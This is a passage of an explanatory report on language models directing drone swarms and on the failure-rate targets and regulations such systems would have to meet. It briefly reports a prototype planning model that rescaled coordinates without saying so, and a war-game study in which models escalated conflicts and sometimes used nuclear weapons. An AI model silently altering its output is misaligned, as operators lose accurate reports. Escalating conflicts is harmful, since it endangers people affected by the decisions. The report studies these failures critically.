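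A separate collision filter runs 20 times a second. It moves each drone towards its target at a speed proportional to the remaining distance. If another drone comes within 0.8 metres, it adds a push away from it of 2(0.8 − d) metres per second, where d is the distance between the two. Suppose the model sends two drones to the same point. Each is then d/2 from the target, and they stop approaching when

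d/2 = 2(0.8 − d),

which gives d = 0.64 metres. The filter therefore starts to act at 0.8 metres but does not guarantee that gap. No drones collided in the tests, even when all ten had to converge on one point or swap places with the drone opposite. However, the simulator gave the filter perfect position data, and the published formula covers only other drones, so it would not steer a drone round a person.

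Planning took an average of 34 seconds for the smallest swarm and about 50 seconds for 30 drones, and some responses took more than 100 seconds. While the model plans, the filter keeps the drones apart, but they can't respond to a new order. Shibu and colleagues call the system "currently unsuitable for time-critical missions". They also warn that the input for more than 30 drones might exceed the amount of text the model can take in. That seems too pessimistic, because at roughly 20 tokens per position even a thousand drones would need only about 20,000 tokens. The time needed to write a thousand targets would probably become a problem before the input length did.

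Drone shows suit this design because the planning can happen days in advance, but the filter still matters. In *Swarm-GPT* (2023), only 21 of 97 simulated choreographies written by a language model were free of collisions before the filter corrected them. A later system with a nearly identical name, *SwarmGPT* (Schuck, Dahanaggamaarachchi and colleagues, 2024), flew up to 20 real drones and 200 simulated ones this way.

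### Finding a fire with up to five drones

A search is harder to plan than a show because nobody knows where the target is. *UAV-SwarmAgent* (Sautenkov, Yaqoot and colleagues, 2026) combines one planning model with a small decision model for each drone. An operator writes a request such as "I need to check the houses; one of them might be on fire". The planning system marks up to 15 places on an old aerial map, and ordinary software divides them among the drones. Every 16 metres along each route, the decision model answers a yes-or-no question about a camera image, such as whether it shows flames or smoke.

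Fixed code divides the routes because of a failure in a prototype where the planning model wrote that code itself. One model rescaled the coordinates without reporting it, which shifted every route.

The drones located the incident in 244 of 255 simulated missions. In five of the failures, the planner had placed no waypoint near the incident. In the other six, a drone flew over the incident but the decision model missed it. Most of the missions (210) involved a burning house. The result was less convincing for vehicle collisions, where the drones found 11 of 15.

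A mission counted as a success if at least one reported image showed the incident. The operator would typically have received 37 images. In the wildfire missions, typically only 57% of the reported images showed the fire. Sautenkov and colleagues chose the questions and alarm thresholds on the maps they tested on, so performance on new maps would probably be lower. The simulation left out wind, batteries and obstacles.

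Extra drones helped less than one might expect. With N drones, the flight took about

332 + 174/N seconds.

Only the second term shrinks as drones are added, because every drone has to fly from the base to the search area and back. The models' work took about 140 + 6.7N seconds with N drones. The combined time is lowest at around five drones, and each drone beyond that would lengthen the mission. This is a rough estimate, since the 6.7 seconds could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 12, and some of the image checking could happen during the flight. But the measured totals are consistent with it. Most of the saving came from going from one drone to two, and beyond two there was no statistically clear gain from one swarm size to the next.

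### What a person's review adds

In both systems, a person can look at the plan before the drones carry it out. *An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this helps. Ten drone operators each flew ten simulated disaster scenes with each of four methods, for 400 trials in all. One drone mapped obstacles, one searched for survivors' body heat and one relayed radio signals. Any collision, lost link or flight into a zone of strong wind ended the mission as a failure. The model was Qwen-14B-Chat, which is small and now very old.

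| Method | Missions completed | Average time | Workload reported (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator writes the program by hand | 87% | 1,295 s | 71.2 |
| Model alone | 11% | 393 s | 68.5 |
| Model with reference material and worked examples | 62% | 387 s | 42.8 |
| The same, with the operator reviewing the plan | 94% | 463 s | 28.3 |

The review added 76 seconds and cut failures from 38% to 6%. Half of the failures without review came from wind zones that appeared at least a minute into the mission, so no plan made before take-off could have included them. Operators who received a weather alert could tell the model to avoid an area, and it then made a new plan. Some of the benefit therefore came from new information rather than human judgement, and software that sent the alert directly to the model might have achieved part of the same benefit.

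The comparison with manual control overstates the model's advantage, because few rescue services would have an operator write and debug Python code during a disaster. The time saved over a normal control screen would be smaller. The difference between 94% and 87% could also be due to chance. Ji and colleagues state that operator approval completely removes the risk of model errors, but six of the hundred reviewed missions still failed.

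### One model supervising ten drones

A supervising model can respond to events that a fixed plan doesn't cover, but it has to keep track of every drone until the last one has landed. *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm* (Iannoli, Sciullo and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a system called Web-of-Drones. Each of six models from 2025 controlled ten simulated drones through function calls and flew each of four missions ten times, for 240 runs in total.

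In the first two missions, the drones had to cover a rectangle of 400 by 300 metres, once with a tool that calculates good positions and once without it. In the third, they had to form a star. In the fourth, they collected readings from four ground sensors, and the model decided whether to switch on irrigation. These are the success rates of five of the models, in percent:

| Model | Cover area, with tool | Cover area, without tool | Form a star | Irrigation |
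|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.7 | 100 | 70 | 50 | 90 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20 | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 60 | 60 | 20 | 30 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 70 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The sixth model, Qwen3 8B, formed the star in 20% of runs, with far more collisions than any other model, and never completed the irrigation mission.

GPT-5.2 scored much higher without the planning tool, but on an easier test. With the tool, every drone had to reach its position, land and switch off its motors. Without it, a run passed if at least one drone took off and landed inside the rectangle and no drones collided. Iannoli and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.2 used the tool badly, but the difference between the tests could explain much of the gap in scores. In several runs with the tool, the model got the drones to their positions but then failed to land them all or switch off their motors.

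To prevent this, the software added a reminder to a model's input when the model tried to finish with drones still in the air. But a model can fail to act on a reminder, because it is only more text. Ordinary code that lands every remaining drone at the end of a mission would be more dependable.

The star was deliberately difficult. The software assigned each drone to a distant position so that their paths were likely to cross, and the final positions were only 5 metres apart. The models were told to keep the drones a safe distance apart, but no separate filter like SkySim's enforced this. There were three collisions in GPT-5.2's runs and two in GLM's. A collision filter takes almost no computing time, so there is little reason to leave collision avoidance to a language model.

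In the irrigation mission, the models had to irrigate if average humidity was below 57% or average temperature was above 30 degrees, a rule that one line of code would have applied correctly every time. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek each collected all the readings in 90% of runs but made the right decision in only 40%. GPT-5.2 tended to irrigate unnecessarily, while DeepSeek tended not to irrigate when it should have.

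This design also burdens the model with a growing amount of text, because it must read every drone's past replies before each decision. The irrigation mission, with its many status checks, used the most tokens. More tokens did not mean better results, and GLM used fewer than GPT-5.2 in both the star and irrigation missions.

### A commander and four pilots

A supervisor has less to do if other models fly the individual drones. Park and colleagues, whose single-drone tests showed how latency makes models lose moving targets, also compared two ways of controlling four simulated drones. In one, a single model received all four camera images and returned four actions at once. In the other, it gave written orders to four copies of Gemini Robotics-ER 2, each of which flew one drone. Each model attempted 30 tasks under each arrangement. These are some of the success rates, in percent:

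| Model | Flies all four drones | Commands four pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 50.0 | 93.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 46.7 | 86.7 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 2 | 53.3 | 76.7 |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 13.3 | 60.0 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 3.3 | 50.0 |

Large models took about 7 seconds per step when they had to produce actions for all four drones in one response, so the drones moved about eight times a minute, compared with 29 times under a commander. Some smaller models confused the images. Qwen3.5-27B chose the same point and distance for all four drones in 75% of its movement commands, although each drone had a different view.

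Most of the comparisons overstate the benefit of adding a commander because they also change which model flies the drones. When Qwen3.5-2B is the commander, a much better model flies them. Gemini Robotics-ER 2 provides the fairest test because it flew the drones both with and without a commander. Adding the commander raised its successes from 16 to 23 out of 30, a smaller gain that could partly be chance. The commander also received an overhead map.

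The scoring also helps groups, since a task counted as solved if any one of the four drones correctly declared arrival. In one task, the drones had to find the matching sign at the end of one of four corridors. Four drones that each entered a different corridor and declared arrival would have passed without reading anything. The hardest task is better evidence. The drones had to read three numbers, add them and enter the corridor marked with the sum. Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5 each did this in 8 of 10 attempts, and their orders contained the correct sum every time. No other commander succeeded in more than 4 of 10, and many of the other commanders' successes were lucky.

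### A separate model on each drone

If every drone has its own language model, the swarm can continue when one drone crashes or the link to the ground fails. The drones then have to tell each other what they find, and the messages can overwhelm small models. In *Managing Context and Communication in Distributed Agentic UAV Swarms*, Iannoli, Trotta and colleagues (2026) tested three ways of handling this problem. Ten simulated drones, each with its own small language model, had to count 5, 10 or 20 moving survivors.

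When the drones forwarded everything to every neighbour, they completed 70% to 85% of missions. They completed none when each model decided what to forward and to whom, probably because the extra decisions took up too much of the models' time and attention. When ordinary code made those decisions, the drones completed every mission.

The code breaks information into short notes and keeps a limited list of notes from each neighbour. Before it forwards a new note, it compares the note with recent ones from that neighbour for similarity in meaning. If they are very similar, it sends nothing, because the neighbour probably has the information already. Otherwise it sends a shortened or complete version, depending on how new the information seems. This reduced the data sent per mission from 6 or 7 megabytes to less than half a megabyte and roughly halved the tokens the models used. The survivor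 counts were also more accurate.

The method may miss small but important differences. "Three survivors by the bridge" and "four survivors by the bridge" have very similar meanings, so the code might treat the second note as a repeat. When a list is full, the code deletes the oldest notes first, even if one describes a hazard that is still there. But it stores the mission instructions separately and never deletes them, so an order to land should not be lost.

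Models do much worse when they have to work out the coordination themselves. *Benchmarking LLMs' Swarm intelligence* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested thirteen models on five group tasks on a flat grid. Each agent saw only the 5 by 5 squares around it and could send short anonymous messages to nearby agents. In the hardest task, at least five agents had to push an obstacle out of an exit together. Only o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 averaged above zero over five runs.

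A published log from that task shows how agents can agree on something impossible. Several agents stood below the obstacle and told each other they were ready to push it left, which the rules allowed only from its right side. One agent announced that the push at one end of the obstacle was "confirmed". Another concluded that enough agents were already at that end and tried to join a push further along. This second agent had tried to move up in each of the four previous rounds, apparently without success.

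Other groups crowded together until no agent could move, or forgot locations that were no longer in their last five observations. More agents helped with pushing the obstacle but made collecting food harder, probably because the agents got in each other's way. Messages strongly affected what individual agents did next, but their content had little connection with whether the group succeeded. The grid waited for every agent before each round, so the test leaves out latency, which would also be a problem for real drones.

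### What fits on a drone

The third design also depends on hardware. *CoNav-UAV* (2026) describes preparations for flying a pair of drones with Jetson computers that have 16 gigabytes of memory. A VLA with 7 billion parameters doesn't fit, because its weights alone need about 16.6 gigabytes. A version with 0.8 billion parameters fits, and its estimated time from image to command is about 0.41 seconds at the 95th percentile. That would be fast enough to choose waypoints, but nobody has yet flown it on the drones.

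*Uni-LaViRA* (2026) ran models on board three ground robots but used remote models for its drone, because a drone can't carry or cool a large enough computer. On the first day of flights, the drone sometimes finished its short plan before the next one arrived, then hovered and had to decide again. A drone that depends on a remote model loses its own decision-maker when the link fails, and if ten drones use the same remote service, one outage stops the models for all ten.

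Engineers can reduce the demand by having the model decide less often. In *LLM-Foraging* (2026), each simulated robot consults its model only when it has delivered an item, reached the central zone, or searched too long without finding anything. Conventional software does everything in between. According to the paper, latency is still likely to be a limiting factor on real robots.

### Outdoors, with an unreliable link

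*Air-Ground Collaboration for Language-Specified Missions in Unknown Environments* (Cladera, Ravichandran et al., 2025) tested a drone and a wheeled robot in real surroundings with traffic and pedestrians. The drone flew a fixed route and built a map of roads and objects. The robot used GPT-4o (2024), accessed over the internet, to decide what the drone should look for and where the robot itself should drive. When the two were out of radio range, the drone flew back towards the robot to deliver the map. Two machines are not really a swarm, and the model did not steer the drone, but this is the most realistic of the tests reviewed here.

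The robot had to investigate a simulated chemical spill about 100 metres away. It succeeded in five of six runs with the drone's map, in none of three without a map, and in all three with a complete map from satellite images. The drone's map helped, though there were few runs.

The system had problems on longer missions. In separate tests of the ground robot alone, two of three runs of a 1,200-metre mission failed. In one, the robot lost its connection to GPT-4o, even though the team had set up extra radio relays. In the other, leaves blown by a gust interfered with its laser scanner. During two demonstrations with the drone, a person had to take over for 7% to 10% of the time, mostly because of buses, kerbs and potholes. Cladera and colleagues want to run the language model on the robot itself so that the robot no longer depends on the connection.

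### Armed swarms

Drone swarms can coordinate without a language model. *LLM-Enabled UAV Dispatch* (2026) cites EGO-Swarm, in which each drone uses conventional algorithms to plan its own path around obstacles, exchange a little information with the other drones and avoid hitting them. Armed forces have begun to use such coordination. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that Ukrainian units had used Swarmer's software in more than a hundred attacks, typically with three drones. The drones adjust their routes and timing among themselves, a task for conventional software.

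People use language models mainly to give orders to drone swarms. In January 2026, the Pentagon opened a contest with prizes of up to $100 million for software that turns a commander's spoken instructions into orders for a swarm. If conventional software then flies the drones, the main danger is a wrong plan, as in SkySim, and a person may have time to check it.

The main military argument for more autonomy is that a drone that makes its own decisions can continue when enemies jam its radio link, while a remotely piloted one becomes useless. This is a strong argument for autonomy on the drone itself but a weak one for large language models, because the most capable models run in data centres and jamming cuts them off just as it cuts off a human pilot. The models small enough to run on a drone did worst in most of these tests.

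Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over this kind of use in February 2026. The Pentagon demanded the freedom to use Anthropic's models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, and stated that frontier AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" for such weapons. The Pentagon denied wanting weapons that operate without human involvement, and objected to a supplier setting limits on lawful military operations. The government then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

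The swarm experiments support Anthropic's claim about reliability, at least for the models tested. A system that fails to land its drones or misapplies a two-part rule is not ready to choose targets. But the experiments tested few of the newest models and involved no weapons. They also can't settle whether a company or the government should decide.

The Pentagon's assurance also does not specify what the human does. If 20 drones each make a decision every ten seconds, a person approving every decision would have half a second for each. Human involvement in a large swarm would therefore usually mean approving a plan or a target area beforehand. Prior approval has limits, however, because conditions can change afterward, as the wind zones in the rescue experiment show.

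Some researchers worry more about models that advise commanders. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had five models play the leaders of eight fictional nations. All five models escalated conflicts unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The models are now very old, a single model played all eight nations in each game, and there were no human players for comparison. The study is a reason for caution about letting models make strategic decisions, but it provides little evidence of how a model would control a drone.

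After 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to start developing rules for autonomous weapons, The Science Diplomat reported. Experts have two years to draft a text. The governments did not decide whether it will be legally binding, and the United States and Russia have resisted making it so.

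## How reliable must such a system be, and can testing show it?

Before building a safety-critical system, engineers set a limit on how often it may fail, and the limit is stricter the more harm a failure could do. The trials described so far did not compare a model with such a limit. They recorded how often the model succeeded, usually over a few dozen or a few hundred attempts, but these limits concern failures so rare that most test campaigns would never include one.

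### The targets engineers already use

IEC 61508 is the main international standard for electronic systems that keep machinery and plants safe. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), each of which limits how often a safety function may fail dangerously. For a function that a plant needs at most once a year, such as an emergency shutdown, the limit is a share of the occasions when the plant needs it. Pepperl+Fuchs, a manufacturer of industrial sensors, lists these limits in its guide. For a function that works more often or all the time, the limit is a rate per hour:

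| Level | Function seldom needed | Function needed often or continuously |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 failure in 10 demands | 1 failure in 100,000 hours |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1 million hours |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 million hours |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million hours |

The standard also prescribes development methods, which become stricter at each level. It does not rely on testing alone to establish these rates for software.

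The target for large aircraft is stricter still. A catastrophic failure, one that could destroy the aircraft, may happen at most once in a billion flight hours on average. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, this number comes from a limit on all of an aircraft's systems together, which should cause less than one accident in 10 million hours. A typical large aircraft is assumed to have about 100 possible failures that could each cause a fatal accident, so each is allowed a hundredth of that rate.

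According to Sassofia (2024), an aviation training company, the target means that nobody should expect the failure during the entire service life of all aircraft of one type. For example, a thousand aircraft that each fly 60,000 hours accumulate 60 million hours, so a failure at the permitted rate has about a 6% chance of happening to at least one of them. Sassofia also notes that designers must assume that any single component can fail on any flight, however improbable that is, and that such a failure must not be catastrophic. A language model could therefore never be the only safeguard against a catastrophe on a large aircraft, even if it hardly ever made a mistake.

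Small drones do not normally have to meet this target. Ramos Silva and Burke note that authorities usually approve a particular small-drone operation after a risk assessment rather than certify the aircraft type.

### From decisions to hours

Tests of language models usually give an error rate per decision. An engineer who wants to compare it with an hourly target has to multiply:

dangerous failures per hour = decisions per hour × share of decisions that are dangerously wrong.

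The supervisor in the earlier example, which decides every ten seconds with a 1% error rate, makes 3.6 errors an hour. If only one error in a thousand is dangerous, it still has 0.0036 dangerous failures an hour, or one about every twelve days. SIL 1, the lowest level, allows at most one about every eleven years. To meet it, the supervisor could make at most one dangerous error in 36 million decisions. To meet the aircraft target, it could make at most one in 360 billion.

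A model that decides twice a second makes twenty times as many decisions as one that decides every ten seconds, so it would need an error rate per decision twenty times lower to be equally reliable. In practice the difference may be smaller, because consecutive decisions are based on nearly the same image and a later one can sometimes correct an earlier one.

A language model can also make existing safety equipment less adequate. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* links the accident rate, for equipment that a plant seldom needs, to the demand rate and the chance of failure on each demand. If a plant needs its emergency shutdown once a year and the shutdown fails once in 1,000 demands, the plant has one accident in 1,000 years on average. If a language model takes over as supervisor and pushes the plant to its limits once a day, the same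 shutdown system fails about once in 1,000 days. The plant would then need a much more reliable shutdown system to keep its original accident rate.

### The rule of three

A simple calculation gives the amount of testing that a target requires. If a system fails in a share p of trials, and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. When that chance is below 5%, a clean record would be surprising, so engineers can rule out that value of p with 95% confidence. The highest value they cannot rule out satisfies

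(1 − p)^n = 0.05, or n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which gives the rule of three:

p ≈ 3/n.

Three hundred clean trials thus show that the failure rate is probably below 1%. (The 95% intervals given earlier for model test scores also have a lower end, which makes their upper end slightly higher, for example 3.6% instead of 3% after 100 clean trials.)

DroneServer's geofence blocked all 62 commands to leave the permitted zone, but by the rule of three, its failure rate could still be as high as about 5%. The evidence for the radio switch that stops the motors is weaker. Ramos Silva and Burke demonstrated it successfully twice, and by the exact formula, two successes rule out only failure rates above 78%.

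Engineers need three million trials without a failure to show a failure rate of one in a million. To show a rate of one in a billion hours, they need three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years, which would take a thousand aircraft flying day and night 340 years. SIL 1 is much easier to show, taking one machine 34 years or a thousand machines less than two weeks. A single failure in n trials raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so engineers need over 50% more trials to show the same rate.

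The rule works only if the trials are a fair sample of the conditions the system will meet. The 62 blocked commands were nearly identical, so the repetitions provided little new information. More varied tests can reveal more. Ramos Silva and Burke found several defects in their own safety layer, including an altitude check that could have hidden a breach of the geofence. They fixed these defects in August 2026, after some of the flights.

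### Attempts to shorten the test

Well before language models, Butler and Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that no practical amount of testing could show that software meets the low failure rates aircraft require. They also considered taking a vote among several versions of a program written by separate teams, but showing that the versions fail independently would take about as much testing.

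Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, using a different calculation. Suppose a system has run for T hours without failing, and the engineer had no idea of its failure rate beforehand. If every rate seemed equally plausible at the start, the chance that it runs for another t hours without failing is

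T / (T + t).

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has only a 50% chance of running another 1,000 without one, and a 9% chance of running another 10,000. To justify more confidence than that, an engineer needs other evidence, such as a proof or a simple design that people can check line by line.

Engineers have evidence besides testing for conventional aircraft software. They write down what the software must do, trace each line of code back to a requirement, and have other people review it. They don't claim to have observed a failure rate of one in a billion hours. Nobody can trace the billions of numbers in a language model back to requirements, so the argument for its reliability has to rest mostly on testing.

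Simulation helps only to a limited extent. Simulating three billion hours with a decision every ten seconds would require about a trillion model calls, which would cost about a billion dollars even at a tenth of a cent each. The result would also hold only for the situations the simulator includes.

Engineers can save much of this effort by testing only dangerous situations. If someone steps in front of a vehicle once in 1,000 hours, and the vehicle may hit a person at most once in a million hours, the model must avoid a collision in at least 999 of every 1,000 such encounters. Testing 3,000 encounters without a collision would show that, whereas testing in ordinary driving would take three million hours. But the engineers have to know which situations are dangerous and how often they occur. This method also misses errors that a model makes in ordinary conditions, such as reporting an obstacle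 that isn't there.

### When the count starts again

A clean test record applies only to the version of the system that was tested and the conditions it was tested in. When a provider replaces a model, the old trials provide little evidence about the new version's failure rate. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for instance, did worse than its predecessor on the hard evacuation question. A new prompt, a different chip or a change to the list of available functions can also alter a model's decisions.

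Moving an unchanged system to another place can also change its failure rate. Suppose a drone's model fails in 0.01% of decisions in clear air and 5% in fog. If 1% of the test took place in fog, the measured failure rate would be about 0.06%. In a harbour with fog 20% of the time, the rate would be about 1%, seventeen times as high.

Frequent updates therefore limit how much reliability testing can show. If a provider replaces its model every six months, a thousand machines running day and night accumulate about 4.4 million hours with each version. A record with no failures over that period would be just enough to show the SIL 2 rate, but the provider would then replace the version. Owners can avoid this by keeping a fixed model on their own computers, though they would miss later improvements.

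The machines would also have to operate for months before the evidence existed. One solution is to let the model make decisions that nobody carries out while a person or a conventional controller stays in charge. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, allows for such "shadow operations" in its draft guidance, according to mefby's blog post on the guidance, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026). Shadow operation reveals many wrong decisions safely, but it can't show how the model would respond to the consequences of its own mistakes, because those mistakes never affect the machine.

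### What 270 million miles can show

Waymo's cars have one of the largest operating records of any autonomous machine. By June 2026, they had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver. In the company's own analysis, they were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, November 2026).

This is much stronger evidence than any simulator could provide. Injury crashes are common enough that Waymo can estimate their rate directly from the record instead of relying on the absence of failures. Deaths are much rarer, at a little over one per 100 million miles driven in the United States. Even if nobody had died in a crash involving a Waymo car, 270 million miles would only show that the rate is probably below 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, which is close to the average for human drivers.

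The record is also small by aviation standards. If the cars average 20 miles an hour, 270 million miles is 13.5 million hours of driving. Three billion hours is more than 200 times that.

Developers who put a general-purpose language model in a car can't use this record as evidence that their own system is safe. It applies to Waymo's cars as a whole, including their laser scanners, radar, maps, purpose-built software and remote support staff, on the roads where Waymo chose to operate. Fortune also reports that California barred the cars from freeways in November 2026, after several drove into a construction closure. Waymo said nobody was hurt. Nobody could have predicted from the average over 270 million miles how the cars would respond to that closure.

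However, other developers can copy the method by starting in a limited area, recording every mile and injury, comparing the system's injury rate with that of people doing the same job in the same place, and expanding only when the results justify it.

### Guidance for industrial plants

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) states that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology environments, where computers and equipment control physical processes such as water treatment and power generation. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre published the guidance with the NSA, the FBI and agencies from five other countries.

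The main concerns of CISA and ASD's ACSC are that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and that a hallucination can give operators false information. The agencies add that AI may respond too slowly for some processes, that engineers often cannot explain its decisions to an auditor, and that AI systems may not meet the strict safety standards for critical infrastructure. Problems can also escalate before an operator notices them.

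The warning covers only decisions about physical safety. The agencies expect plants to use language models mostly in business systems, with data exported from the control network. Where AI influences a process, they recommend limiting its active control unless a human is in the loop. They also want plants to be able to return to conventional automation or manual control if the AI fails.

The agencies give no measured failure rates, and they wrote before the 2026 models came out. Newer models make fewer mistakes, as the tests above show, but that alone doesn't remove the objection, because a plant owner would still need evidence that errors are rare enough. Testing can't provide that evidence for the higher safety levels.

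### Draft rules for aviation

No published aviation standard yet explains how to assure the safety of AI. A joint committee of SAE International, an engineering association, and EUROCAE, which develops European aviation standards, has been working on one since 2019. In *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on the draft, the committee limits the first edition to models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. That edition also excludes functions whose failure would have hazardous or catastrophic effects.

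The committee limits the standard to less critical functions for two reasons. Engineers cannot directly understand a complex model or trace its inner workings to the aircraft's requirements, and such a new technology may cause problems that nobody has foreseen. Most large language models seem to fall outside the first edition anyway, because their training includes methods other than learning from labelled examples. The committee planned to publish the standard in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026.

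EASA is willing to consider language models within narrow limits. EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of its non-binding concept paper on AI for comment until 12 August. According to Ramos Silva and Burke, the draft treats a large general-purpose model as an off-the-shelf component, because the user has no control over how the developer designed it. Such a model could be used only at assurance level D, the lowest level with any requirements, and could contribute only to hazards that slightly degrade safety.

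In a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) explains why AI needs extra evidence. A model's performance depends heavily on its data and can change when its surroundings or the model itself changes, and engineers may be unable to describe its behaviour fully in requirements. These are largely why the count of clean trials has to start again. EASA also warns that people may trust a system too much or too little, and that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough by itself.

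### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, classifies many safety components as high-risk because their failure could endanger the life and health of many people. These include AI that performs a safety function in road traffic or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, and safety components of certain products that need an independent inspection.

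The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks throughout each system's life, keep records, enable human oversight, and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness. It does not set a maximum failure rate, so an engineer who wants a number still has to take it from a standard such as IEC 61508.

These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act itself lists, such as power supply, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The European Commission had proposed a delay because the technical standards companies need to comply were not ready.

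For aircraft, EASA translates the Act's requirements into separate aviation rules, and it published a proposal for this in November 2025. The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes, so it would not apply to an armed swarm.

### Does a good monitor make the model's reliability irrelevant?

Supporters of run-time assurance can object that all these targets apply to the whole machine, not to the model. If a verified monitor stops every dangerous command, the model only has to be good enough to be useful. The rate of dangerous failures is then

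d × q + u,

where d is the number of dangerous commands per hour that the monitor can recognise, q is the share of these it fails to stop, and u is the number of dangerous commands per hour that it cannot recognise at all.

The first term supports the objection. Suppose a model gives a recognisable dangerous command once in ten hours and the monitor misses one in a million of them. The missed commands then cause one failure in 10 million hours, the limit for SIL 3, even though the model is unreliable. Engineers can also test a simple monitor much faster than a model. DroneServer's checks take about 0.12 milliseconds, so one computer could run three billion of them in about four days. Three billion calls to the fastest model in those tests, one after another, would take 57 years. Engineers may even be able to prove that simple code handles every possible input correctly.

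The second term weakens the argument. If just one dangerous command in a thousand is of a kind the monitor can't recognise, such as an order to fly to a wrong but permitted destination, the same model causes an additional failure every 10,000 hours, or about every fourteen months. That rate is ten times the limit for SIL 1, and a better monitor of the same kind would not reduce it. Faulty sensor data would add further failures, however thoroughly engineers had tested the monitor's code.

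The argument is thus convincing for hazards that a sensor can detect, such as a drone leaving a zone or hitting a wall, but weak when safety depends on understanding a situation, which is usually the reason for adding a language model. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets (2026)* cites a review that reached a similar conclusion for machine learning in general. The review found that run-time monitoring, formal verification and design restrictions each satisfy only some certification objectives, and that no single method is sufficient at every level of risk.

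EASA's draft accepts the idea of an independent system that monitors and overrides the AI. Ramos Silva and Burke conclude that, under the draft's limits, an operational version of DroneServer could base safety claims only on a monitor and a stop function that engineers had assured, not on the model. Their prototype does not yet have these.

### Is it enough to be better than a person?

Another objection is that people fail far more often than once in a billion hours. If a model causes fewer accidents than the person it replaces, holding it to a stricter target could lead to more deaths. Waymo's record makes this a serious argument, since an 82% reduction in injury crashes would be a large benefit even though the cars still crash.

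However, a language model on a drone should be compared with a conventional autopilot, a script, and a person assisted by either, as well as with an unaided human pilot. A model that beats the unaided pilot may still be a worse choice than one of these alternatives. DroneServer's script, for example, passed missions that many of the models failed.

People also set a demanding standard for avoiding the worst accidents. Human drivers travel tens of millions of miles per death, so a developer needs hundreds of millions of miles of driving to show that a machine has a lower death rate. For most of the uses in this report, such as supervising a reactor or directing a swarm, nobody has published a comparable figure for human operators.

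Even if automated cars crash less often on average than human drivers, they can carry a new kind of risk that an average over past years doesn't show. Human drivers make their mistakes at different times, but a faulty update can cause a thousand cars to make the same mistake on the same day.

EASA's draft gives some weight to the argument. According to mefby, a system that demonstrably makes operations safer could qualify for an assurance level one step lower than usual. The level cannot drop below a fixed minimum, and the reduction never applies to the most catastrophic failures. This seems a sensible compromise because it rewards a proven benefit without accepting a greater risk of disaster in exchange for better average safety.

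Engineers can also lower the reliability target by limiting the harm a failure could do. For failures with only minor effects, aviation guidance gives a reference rate of one per thousand flight hours. Demonstrating that rate requires 3,000 hours without a failure, which ten light drones flying continuously in an empty building could accumulate in less than two weeks. The same model flying a heavy drone over a crowd would have to meet a target too strict for any test to confirm.
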